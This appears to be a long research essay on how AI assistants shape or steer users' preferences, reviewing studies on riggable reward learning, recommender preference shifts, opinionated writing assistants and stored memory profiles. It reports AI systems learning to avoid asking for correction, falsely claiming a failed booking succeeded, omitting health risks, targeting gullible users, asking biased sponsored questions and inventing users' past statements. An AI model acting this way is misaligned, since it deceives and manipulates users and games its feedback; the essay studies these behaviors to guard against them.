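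An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it earns the point if the other side wins instead. The chance that a white win will earn it the point is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will flip the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

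Armstrong and colleagues prove that uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. They also prove that an agent that maximizes its reward under an unriggable process never chooses a plan that is certain to do worse than some alternative on every goal it might learn.

Riggable processes lack this protection. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whatever its goal. It still asks her, because the 9 points it would net as a banker are more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Yet it would have scored one point more under either goal by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues show that every riggable process can produce this kind of waste if the possible goals are suitably relabeled.

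There is also a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average goal, provided that the set of possible worlds considered is large enough. The agent's best behavior is the same under both processes, so the chess player would still lose on purpose. Making a process uninfluenceable in this formal sense therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent pursues what anyone had in mind.

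In a simulation, a robot could walk to a pile of money or a stethoscope, each tied to a possible career, and could first ask either parent which career to pursue. In one version, both parents would have said doctor. Without asking, the robot treated the two careers as equally likely to be its goal, so the money was worth an average of 5 points. Asking would have left it with at most 1 point. It learned to avoid both parents and take the money, for an expected 4.9 points after the cost of walking. Under the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1. An agent whose score depends on the answers it gets may therefore avoid asking.

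The proposed remedy is to have the system aim at the answer people would have given without its influence. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on. With the 100 people, the assistant would aim at what they would have said if asked the plain question. Nobody can observe that answer directly once a person has heard the leading question, but the randomly chosen comparison group gives an estimate for the population.

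The remedy requires designers to specify the counterfactual in advance. In the simulation, they specified that the robot would have gone to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition, as the father's would have been if they had specified him. The designers therefore make the choice between the parents, and the robot no longer can. That is reasonable if one parent has more authority, but it is harder to say which wording of a question does.

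The robot must also be able to predict what would have happened, and someone has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a serious drawback, because being able to correct a system's goal is one of the main reasons for having it learn from people.

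### Earlier, current or later preferences

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve if those preferences can change. They imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, since that is easier than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

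Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. They add the person's cognitive state, which the AI's actions can also change. It includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good according to one and bad according to another. They call the extended model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

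In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Before he believes in them, he rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he experiences them, showing him three theories gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is a higher total than leaving him alone.

Using Bob's initial preferences instead would protect him only if he didn't start out as a believer. If he did, the AI would keep him one, and if he lost interest by chance, it would draw him back in. Serving initial preferences can also mean pushing someone into a change. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate each step at −10 by his new standards.

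Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward moving people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the person miserable |
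| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how preferences develop | Blocks welcome influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick influence and makes the AI less capable |
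| Privileged reward | The one the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which is correct |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often leaves only inaction |

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows an AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. Among the options that pass, it picks one that no other option improves on by all of those reward functions. The leading question fails this test if the 30 people then receive A, because they are worse off by their earlier preference. But music lessons that lead a pupil to love opera also fail if the pupil would originally have preferred to skip them.

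They place ordinary RLHF closest to final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore win by being better or by changing the standard annotators use to judge it.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. They assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, so the difficulty doesn't come from missing information. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, if Bob dreaded exercise until he had tried it, most people would be less troubled by the AI's behavior. The model can't directly represent people's preferences about how they are influenced. This is a gap because many people would object to being tricked into a view but not to being persuaded of the same view by an argument.

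Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to fill this gap. They find ParetoUD too conservative and argue that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, so designers should set limits on how. One limit is that people should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. The people who switched to A would probably pass this test, because they would be judging with the preference the question gave them. Designers would therefore have to rely mainly on the separate limits on manipulation that Kanwal and Tran also want.

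They also distinguish what an AI does from how it presents options and asks for input, and they make designers responsible for the latter. That division is useful for a website with fixed forms but less clear for an assistant that writes its own questions, since the same training determines both what it recommends and how it asks.

### Penalizing shifts in preference

A developer who can't say which changes in users' preferences are good could still discourage large ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this with simulated users of a content recommender. They first trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, to predict how their preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody had used yet.

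They then used two standards for acceptable change. The first was users' initial preferences. The second was how those preferences would have developed if the system had shown users random content, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. The penalized recommender still earned reward for engagement, but also for choices that users would have valued under either standard.

These are the results for recommenders trained to maximize long-term reward:

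| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drove users into a narrow range of preferences. Its content engaged them but had negative value by the preferences they would otherwise have had. The total was higher with the penalty, as expected, because the penalized recommender was trained to increase it. The more useful result is that the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%.

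Real developers don't know exactly how users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on the predictive model alone. Measured by the simulated users' true preferences, the penalized recommender again did much better, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalized one. But the predictive model estimated the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice its true value. The model still ranked the two correctly, but a developer relying on it would have underestimated how badly the unpenalized recommender was doing.

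The researchers built the simulation so that manipulating users would help the system increase engagement. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage, and users tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see. The researchers also assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices. The study shows that a penalty can work when influence is predictable and increases engagement, but it doesn't measure how common or predictable such influence is among real users.

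A developer could apply the same idea to questions by training an assistant partly on how well its recommendations suit the answers of a comparison group that heard a different wording. But random content can still influence people, and so can a randomly chosen question. This kind of penalty also applies whether a user has been manipulated or has learned something, so it discourages both.

### When a system gains by steering the answer

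In the opening example, the leading question may be an accident. In that case, a designer wrote it carelessly and the assistant repeats it. Nothing in training rewards the 30 changes of mind, which are a side effect of asking.

Now suppose the assistant can write its own questions but can only supply option A, and its training rewards it for each satisfied user. The plain question produces 50 satisfied users and the leading question produces 80. If the assistant tries both during training, it will come to favor the leading question because that question earns more reward, even if it doesn't understand that it is influencing anyone.

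Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on changing reward functions, say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal way of pursuing it changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with inaction. This definition is broad enough to include changes that result from the best strategy but don't improve its score, which are closer to side effects.

A stricter test keeps the question's effect on people but removes its effect on the score. Suppose a separate survey asks everyone the plain question first, and the assistant earns reward only for users whose survey answer matched what they received. The assistant now scores 50 with either wording. If it would then stop preferring the leading question, it had been using that question for the extra reward.

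Training can therefore give a system an incentive to steer people when three conditions hold. First, the reward depends on answers or ratings that people give after the system has had a chance to influence them. Second, the system controls something that affects those answers, such as the wording. Third, the system tries enough different behaviors during training to find behaviors that increase the reward, and training then reinforces them.

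How far ahead the system plans also affects its incentives, and a shorter period isn't always better. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where one action permanently changes a person's preferences. They prove that if the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will make the change. Planning over a shorter period removes incentives for influence that takes time to increase reward. It doesn't remove the incentive for clickbait, which earns reward immediately and loses trust later, so in that case planning further ahead helps.

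In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training.

In one set of conversations, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs down if the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that it had booked the trip, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to mind that the booking failed. In another set, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. The assistant learned to leave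 out the risks, because in this simulation users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.

Most people probably would not reward an assistant for encouraging their worst impulses. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of the users who came for therapy-like conversations rewarded this. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful behavior but treated almost everyone else normally, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

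Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect on the harmful behavior, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that models learn in training to find and exploit such weaknesses where they exist, but they don't show how many real users have them. OpenAI's trouble with the GPT-4o update shows at least that approval ratings can make a widely used model behave worse.

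An assistant can also get a convenient answer without changing anyone's preferences. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated a shopping assistant that asked one question before a separate system recommended one of two products. The recommender didn't know which product had a sponsor. In one case, the sponsored headphones were more comfortable, the rival pair was better on another feature, and both had the same battery life. The assistant asked, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

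One simulated user cared most about comfort. Another cared most about the feature on which the rival headphones were better, but cared more about comfort than battery life. Asked to choose between comfort and battery life, both truthfully answered comfort, and both got the sponsored headphones. Nothing in the conversation showed the assistant which user it was talking to. By Li's scoring, the sponsored headphones were better than the rival for the first user (0.801 against 0.530) but worse for the second (0.525 against 0.760).

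Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question like this one. The biased question left users worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. When Li told the assistant only that the platform would benefit from one product and that the assistant should remain helpful, the recommendations didn't change. The bias appeared only when Li told the assistant to leave out the rival's main advantage. The experiment shows how much a biased question can change recommendations, but not that training would lead an assistant to ask one.

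Li also had a language model review 20 of the biased conversations. The model rated every recommendation as consistent with what the user had said, including five that left the user clearly worse off. It detected the problem only when it also checked whether the question had covered the main trade-off between the products.

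## How an AI assistant can ask without supplying the answer

The shopping assistant that asked about comfort and battery life got a truthful answer, but it had asked about the wrong features. An assistant can also ask about the right feature and learn nothing, because the shopper has never thought about it. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can't say how deep the lugs (the ridges on the sole) should be without knowing that lug depth affects which terrain is safe. Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin use this example in *Beyond expert users* and argue that an assistant should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. But giving this help also gives the assistant more chances to choose people's preferences for them.

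### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and her co-authors borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

| Kind of feature | What people need before they can state a preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Only a question | Price |
| Experience | Examples to react to | A slogan printed on a shirt |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

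In one model, a simulated user starts with preferences about a few features. When the assistant brings up another feature in the right way, the user forms a preference about it and keeps it permanently. Explaining the difference between viscose and lyocell gives such a user a new preference, but just asking them to choose between the two does not.

The researchers tested five language models with 300 simulated users who were looking for clothes, films or books. The assistant talked with each user for up to five turns, then searched a catalog and recommended five items. It succeeded if the user picked the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it knew all of a user's preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. None of the five models explained a technical feature without being asked. All five have newer successors.

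Unformed preferences explain only part of that drop. GPT-5.2 scored 27.7% with these users, and only 57.0% even with users who could answer any question directly. GPT-4.1-mini's score also rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of its examples with complete lists of features.

### A preference fixed in advance

Each simulated user has a target item, the last thing a real customer bought or rated highly. The user's preferences are the features of that item, so someone who enjoyed a film without martial arts counts as wanting no martial arts. For films, this gives each user about 88 preferences. The simulated users in Bose and colleagues' experiments cared about only two to four criteria per task on average.

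Saracay and colleagues used each customer's past purchases and ratings to decide which features that customer could already talk about. In one strange result, all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could say which author they wanted.

The target also prevents the assistant from leading the user astray. No matter how the assistant explains a feature, the user ends up preferring whatever the target item has. An assistant that praised lyocell and disparaged viscose would do as well as a fair one. The benchmark therefore measures how well an assistant brings out hidden preferences that already exist, which is closer to Simonson's idea of dormant preferences than to Slovic's idea that people construct preferences when asked.

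The researchers also asked 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the collar or the shoulder style, participants could state a preference, ask for examples, ask for an explanation, or say they didn't care. Everyone asked for help at least once. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

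The researchers treated any written reply other than "I don't care" as evidence that the participant had formed a preference. One person might realize from the examples that she has always disliked dropped shoulders, while another might name whichever style came first. Both would count as successes. The study shows that people can answer after some help, but not that they would give the same answer after seeing different examples.

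Researchers could test whether examples help people learn their own taste or lead them to invent a preference. They could show randomly chosen groups different examples of the same styles, ask again some weeks later without the examples, and find out whether people liked the sweater once they had worn it. If people had learned something about their taste, the groups should agree, and their answers should predict how satisfied they were.

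Even without such a test, the case for explaining is strong when people can connect the explanation to something they already know. Someone with wide feet who learns that some boots run narrow can use that fact at once. But someone choosing a shoulder style may have almost nothing to go on except the examples an assistant shows, so the assistant should at least vary them.

Timing may also matter. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people a series of conversations with a recommender and asked which reply they preferred. Early on, most wanted questions about features, such as a film's genre. As the user's wishes became more specific, they increasingly wanted to choose between particular films. This is evidence of how people like to be asked, but not of which method gets more accurate answers.

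### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on writing assistants show how easily software can supply an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. As they typed, about a third saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had prompted to argue that social media is good for society. Another third saw suggestions arguing the opposite, and the rest wrote without suggestions.

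In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the bias, and even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

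The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before they started, in case asking beforehand made people feel committed to their answers. These recollections had also shifted toward the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. So an assistant can't reliably find out someone's earlier opinion by asking them to recall it.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a follow-up in 2026 with 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes it in detail. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardized testing in education. Those who used a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted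 none of the suggested words.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance. People who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, and the control group didn't move. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it right afterwards made a difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

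Williams-Ceci and her colleagues can't yet explain why writing with the assistant has more effect than reading its arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people rework a suggestion in their own tone and support it with their own experiences, so the assistant's framing becomes part of their reasoning. The Lund participants who explained a political answer they hadn't given did something similar. But reworking suggestions doesn't easily explain why people who accepted none also shifted their views.

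These assistants were far more one-sided than an ordinary one. In the 2023 study, 86% of the complete sentences they suggested supported the assigned view. The experiments also measured opinions only shortly after the writing task.

### Assistants told to stay neutral

Telling an assistant not to take sides doesn't prevent it from influencing people. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas. Before advising on the second one, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a fourth group read a fixed list of AI-generated considerations. The researchers told the models to help people reason without recommending anything, and the instructions didn't mention any values.

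Right after giving this advice, the people who had chatted gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, mostly because the people who had chatted cared more about values such as personal advancement. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this if the conversation had brought certain considerations to mind without changing what people valued.

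*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports a similar effect in spoken conversations, using a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with a control group, an assistant arguing for "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points in that direction, and one arguing for "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. An assistant that took no side moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough", about as much as the assistant arguing for "too far" moved them in the opposite direction.

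In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 9 of 29 people changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, compared with 16 of 27 who talked to one that always disagreed with them. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so some of the nine might have changed their minds without one. Changing one's mind after hearing both sides can also be a good outcome, but an assistant that sees only the final answer can't tell whether it informed the person or steered them.

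### Stored profiles as swapped answers

A stored profile can influence people after they have answered, as the swapped photographs did. Suppose a user once asked for a quick summary before a meeting, and her assistant stored the line "prefers short, simple answers". Months later she finds this line on a settings page that doesn't show her original request. She may accept it, and if the assistant asks why she likes short answers, she can easily think of a reason, such as being busy.

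An inaccurate line in a user's profile is probably the closest everyday counterpart of a swapped answer. A laboratory swap replaces one answer with another, whereas a profile more often turns a remark about one occasion into a general rule. Such a line is harder to reject because it is partly true. The user also has to remember a conversation from months ago, and people catch fewer swaps after a delay of only a few days.

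*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored about people who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request, such as a message containing the word "remember". More than half contained psychological information, for example that a user feared failure when making career decisions. The researchers found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16% went beyond the user's words, though these inferences weren't necessarily wrong.

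Wrong entries can also be hard to remove. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), researchers told a model to remove an entry from its memory of a user only if a new message directly contradicted it. The instruction was meant to imitate real memory systems, which tend to keep what they have. Under such a rule, the line about short answers stays until the user happens to contradict it.

That may never happen, because she can't see what the line leads the assistant to leave out, so she has no reason to look for a cause. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested almost exactly this entry in 100 scenarios and found that it led assistants to omit information people needed for a decision, without telling them.

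Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether users accept and defend a false preference planted in an assistant's memory. The closest study, *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), involved 20 people at one organization. A language model read their workplace conversations and rated their communication style. The participants, who had already rated themselves, then compared the two sets of ratings and read quotations supporting the model's. They caught some mistakes, but some of them also moved their own ratings toward the model's.

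They may have learned something about themselves from the quotations or simply deferred to the model. The model tended to overrate people on socially desirable traits, so agreeing with it was sometimes flattering. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) describes how Spotify gives listeners a "listening personality" such as The Connoisseur. Few people are likely to argue with that label, just as few of the New York voters argued when the experimenter called them open-minded.

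People do reject some of an AI's false memories. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user objected when an AI companion inferred that the user wanted a listener rather than guidance: "I do not need him to be a listener." Another had to correct an invented backstory for a fictional character. But in interviews, people can only report the errors they noticed.

Users may also sense that a profile is influencing them without thinking worse of the assistant. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that used people's personal context changed their decisions, and they reported feeling more influenced. Their ratings of its advice and of their trust in it hardly changed.

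### Changing the question

Neutral wording is the easiest remedy. "Would you like more detail, less, or about the same?" is better than "Would you like a more thorough answer?", because "thorough" makes one option sound superior. But a question with no loaded words can still steer people by what it leaves out, as Li's question about comfort and battery life did. With enough users, randomly assigning them different wordings can show how much the wording affects their answers.

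A "no preference" option lets people avoid inventing an answer. Everyone in the sweater study chose "I'm not sure" at least once, which suggests that they would have invented some preferences if they had been required to type an answer. Bose and colleagues include indifference among the possible answers in their model. If someone cares about three of 15 criteria and an assistant asks about five chosen at random, on average only one will matter to them, and they will have no opinion on the other four.

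Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of attempts to find out people's preferences led to replies that suited them less well than a generic reply. If the assistant offers a "no preference" option, some people will choose it to save effort, and the assistant will miss weak but real preferences. The option should also be separate from "I'm not sure", because someone who isn't sure may want an explanation.

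Asking a question again with the wording reversed can expose people who tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose 70% of users say yes to "Do you prefer short answers?" and 60% of the same users say yes to "Do you prefer detailed answers?" At least 30% said yes to both. Some of them may want different things on different occasions, but a profile based on either question alone would be misleading. Asking both versions doubles the number of questions, and people who remember their first answer may make the second one match. Exact opposites are also hard to write, as the "deplorable" and "commendable" statements in the Swedish moral survey showed.

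Randomizing the order of options is easy and works well for groups. If a fifth of users pick whichever of two options comes first and the rest are evenly divided, the first option gets 60% of the choices with a fixed order, while each option gets about 50% with a random order. But the recorded preferences of that fifth still depend only on the order they saw. To identify those users, the assistant would have to ask everyone twice, once in each order.

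### Checking the answer

An assistant could also show the rejected option again when it asks someone to confirm a choice. Wu's annotators and the participants in the card trick saw only one option while they explained their choice. Some indirect evidence suggests that seeing both would help. Grassi's participants caught more of the swapped color photographs on a later sheet showing every pair than they had when the swaps happened. But they knew about the swaps by then, and the sheet didn't help with faces.

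Seeing alternatives may also remind people that they still have a choice. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated interfaces, such as a party budget with a pie chart, and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests, but they often said that a polished design had kept them from considering changes. One explained that "having already seen it, my thinking converged on it". Participants probably made some of the requests only because the researchers asked, and the same problem makes the sweater study hard to interpret.

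Showing someone both options reopens the decision, and they may switch if they found the options about equally good. This takes time, but a switch also shows the assistant that the preference was weak. Routine confirmation is more wasteful. In the shopping benchmark, GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already stated clearly.

Asking again after a delay works best against short-lived influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, most of the shift disappeared after one more task. So an assistant that has just discussed a dilemma with someone shouldn't store what they say then as one of their lasting values. Waiting helps less when the influence lasts, as it did for the Lund participants who still leaned toward their false political answers a week later, and it doesn't help someone who needs boots by tomorrow.

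### Checking the profile

A profile could quote the user instead of only summarizing. An entry like "In March, before a meeting, you asked for a quick summary" shows her how little evidence there is for a general rule. In Shang and colleagues' study, quotations like this helped people spot mistakes. The date is useful too, because some information soon becomes outdated. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* thought that if an AI had to remember a passing mood, a week was long enough.

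Quotations make a profile longer and add private material to it. Even accurate quotations can mislead, because the system chooses which ones to include. Shang and colleagues told their model to look for moments when a person displayed a given trait, which makes it more likely to find supporting examples than exceptions.

Each quotation should link to the original message, because a model can make up quotations. When Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an assistant with a talkative simulated user, the assistant learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them as its own.

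A profile that quotes someone word for word can still misrepresent what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people gave urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, but urgency didn't predict which emails they wanted help with.

Developers could measure how carefully users check their profiles by planting an occasional error, if users agreed in advance that a few lines might be false. The assistant would reveal each planted error right after the review and never act on it. Suppose users corrected 40% of the planted errors and 4% of all the other lines. If real errors were as easy to spot as planted ones, and users never corrected a line that was right, then 10% of the other lines were wrong before the review (4% divided by 40%), and 6% would still be wrong after it.

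People who know that some lines may be false will probably check more carefully than usual. The Chilean students caught far more swaps after meeting an incompetent researcher. The extra care would make the test a poor measure of how people normally behave, but it might also be the test's main benefit.

Planted errors could also change people's preferences, since someone who accepts and defends a false line may keep believing it. Wu obtained participants' consent to the study, explained the swaps afterwards, and saw no foreseeable harm in the deception. This approach seems reasonable when people are judging AI replies to other people's questions. But the follow-up to Jakesch and colleagues' study gives some reason for caution with personal profiles, because telling people about the assistant's bias afterwards didn't undo its effect. Developers should plant errors only about trivial matters,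 and never about health or money.

### The cost of asking more

Most of these checks require more questions, and every question is another chance to influence the answer. Asking whether a person prefers short answers in two wordings and two orders, then repeating this a week later, takes eight questions. By the end, the person will have thought about short answers far more than they otherwise would, and may have talked themselves into a view.

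A developer can measure how much wording and order matter without asking anyone twice by dividing users into four groups and giving each group a different combination of the two. This doesn't reveal which individuals have a firm preference, though.

When helping one person, an assistant should ask only when the answer would change what it does and a wrong guess would be hard to undo. It can guess how long a reply should be, because the person can ask for more. It should ask about foot width before recommending hiking boots, because the person may not find out that the boots are too narrow until they are well into a hike.

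Another way to ask less is to infer some preferences from others. Bose and colleagues' method needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions than the method it was compared with, partly because it used what it had learned about other users to infer answers to questions it never asked. But if an assistant stores such a guess as "prefers worked examples", the user may later take it for something she once said, so the profile should label it as a guess.

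## What an AI should aim at when no answer existed beforehand

In a hypothetical survey, a voter marks her support for a higher gasoline tax as 65 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favor). The tablet then shows her answer as 25. She doesn't notice the change, and defends that answer by saying the tax would be unfair to people who need a car for work. A week later, still unaware of the change, she marks 40. The Lund political experiments produced many cases like hers.

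Suppose her AI assistant has all three numbers, along with the fact that the 25 was false. It has to decide whether her morning news summary should lead with the campaign for the tax or the one against it, and she can change its choice with a tap. She has also set aside $200 for whichever side she supports in a coming referendum, and the assistant can't recover the money after sending it. The assistant could treat the 65, the 40 or neither as her real view.

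### Asking more often

If she has a stable preference and her answers are noisy reports of it, the assistant should collect more answers. The usual model of such noise is Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticizes. For two options, it is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in their values multiplied by β, a measure of how reliably the person picks the better one. If A is worth 1 more than B, she picks A 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

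No value of β describes the voter, because in the model her answers vary around a fixed point, and in reality that point moved. Averaging her answers gives a result that depends on when the assistant asked. If it has four answers averaging 65 from before the error and 12 averaging 40 from after it, the overall average is 46, slightly against the tax. With 12 from before and four from after, it is 59, in favor.

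Someone who believes in a stable preference could reply that the error pushed the voter away from hers and that she will drift back. This is plausible, since the Lund participants who had explained a false answer lost about a third of their shift within a week. If the voter's shift also shrank by a third each week, she would be in favor again after two weeks, at about 54. But the experiments ended after a week, so nobody knows whether the drift continues. A longer study could test this if it left people unaware of the swaps. If their answers never returned to the original ones, it would be hard to keep calling those the stable preferences.

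Asking more questions could also distort a person's preference, because someone who picks the wrong option by mistake may come to prefer it. A person who reports her preference correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers. Averaging her answers relies on these mistakes not changing her preference.

### The Lund researchers' dilemma

One could say instead that the voter never had a preference about the tax, which is why a tablet could give her one. Johansson and colleagues call this "a barbed bitter bullet to bite". Her first answer looked like any other survey answer, so if it reflected no preference, many other answers may not either. In their experiment, people nearly always chose the same face again if nobody had swapped it, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a real preference.

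The alternative is to accept that both of her answers expressed real preferences. In that case, a card trick or a faulty screen can reverse a real preference within minutes, and satisfying such a preference seems much less important.

The dilemma is less severe if one separates two questions that the word "real" conflates, whether she holds the view and whether anyone should act on it. She probably did favor the tax when she marked 65, and she is probably mildly against it now. Whether a view she acquired from a false record should determine where her $200 goes remains an open question. Surveys can still be useful as reports of what people thought when asked, but a system that acts on the answers needs some further reason to trust them.

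Johansson and colleagues also doubt that anyone in everyday life would rely on a single statement or choice to understand another person's needs. A starving person will nearly always want food, whatever they write on a form. The tax is different because the voter's other behavior may give little evidence of what they would want.

### Past answers as precedents

Nick Chater, a behavioral scientist and one of Johansson's co-authors on the face experiment, takes a more radical view in his book *The Mind Is Flat*. According to Penguin's page for the book, he argues that people have no hidden depths and improvise their motives and thoughts in the moment, drawing on past experience. In their review, Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) trace the argument to research on vision. People can miss large changes to a picture if the changes happen during a blink, which suggests that they don't hold in mind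 the detailed image they seem to see. Chater extends this conclusion to beliefs and desires.

If he is right, the voter's answers are more like court rulings than reports of a preference she already had. No verdict exists before the first ruling, but later rulings tend to follow it. Her 65 counts as a precedent. She never gave the false 25, so it doesn't count, but she did give the 40 and the argument about people who need a car. The assistant would then have an older precedent in favor and a newer one against, along with her argument for the newer one.

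Courts have rules for such conflicts, including rules about rulings obtained by fraud, but Chater's view of the mind provides none for the voter's case. It implies that the assistant can't discover the right answer by probing further, but it doesn't settle how much an answer should count if a false record led to it.

The Times Higher Education reviewer of Chater's *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) welcomes the idea that people constantly improvise but is reluctant to accept that they have no desires, motives or fears. Choice blindness doesn't establish that claim. People object to more swaps when they are sure of their original choice, and the Argentine voters kept their candidate when a false total favored the other one. Chater could answer that these people were following stronger precedents, such as years of voting for one side. That may be true, but a long and consistent set of precedents works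 much like a stable preference, and an assistant could usually treat the two alike. The tax case is harder because she has so few precedents.

### What she would want without errors

Another approach is to serve the preference she would have if she knew the facts and made no mistakes. Economists call this preference purification. It works well when everyone can agree on what the mistake is. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy suppliers that sell the same product at different prices. Nobody needs a theory of the mind to say that a customer who picks the more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake.

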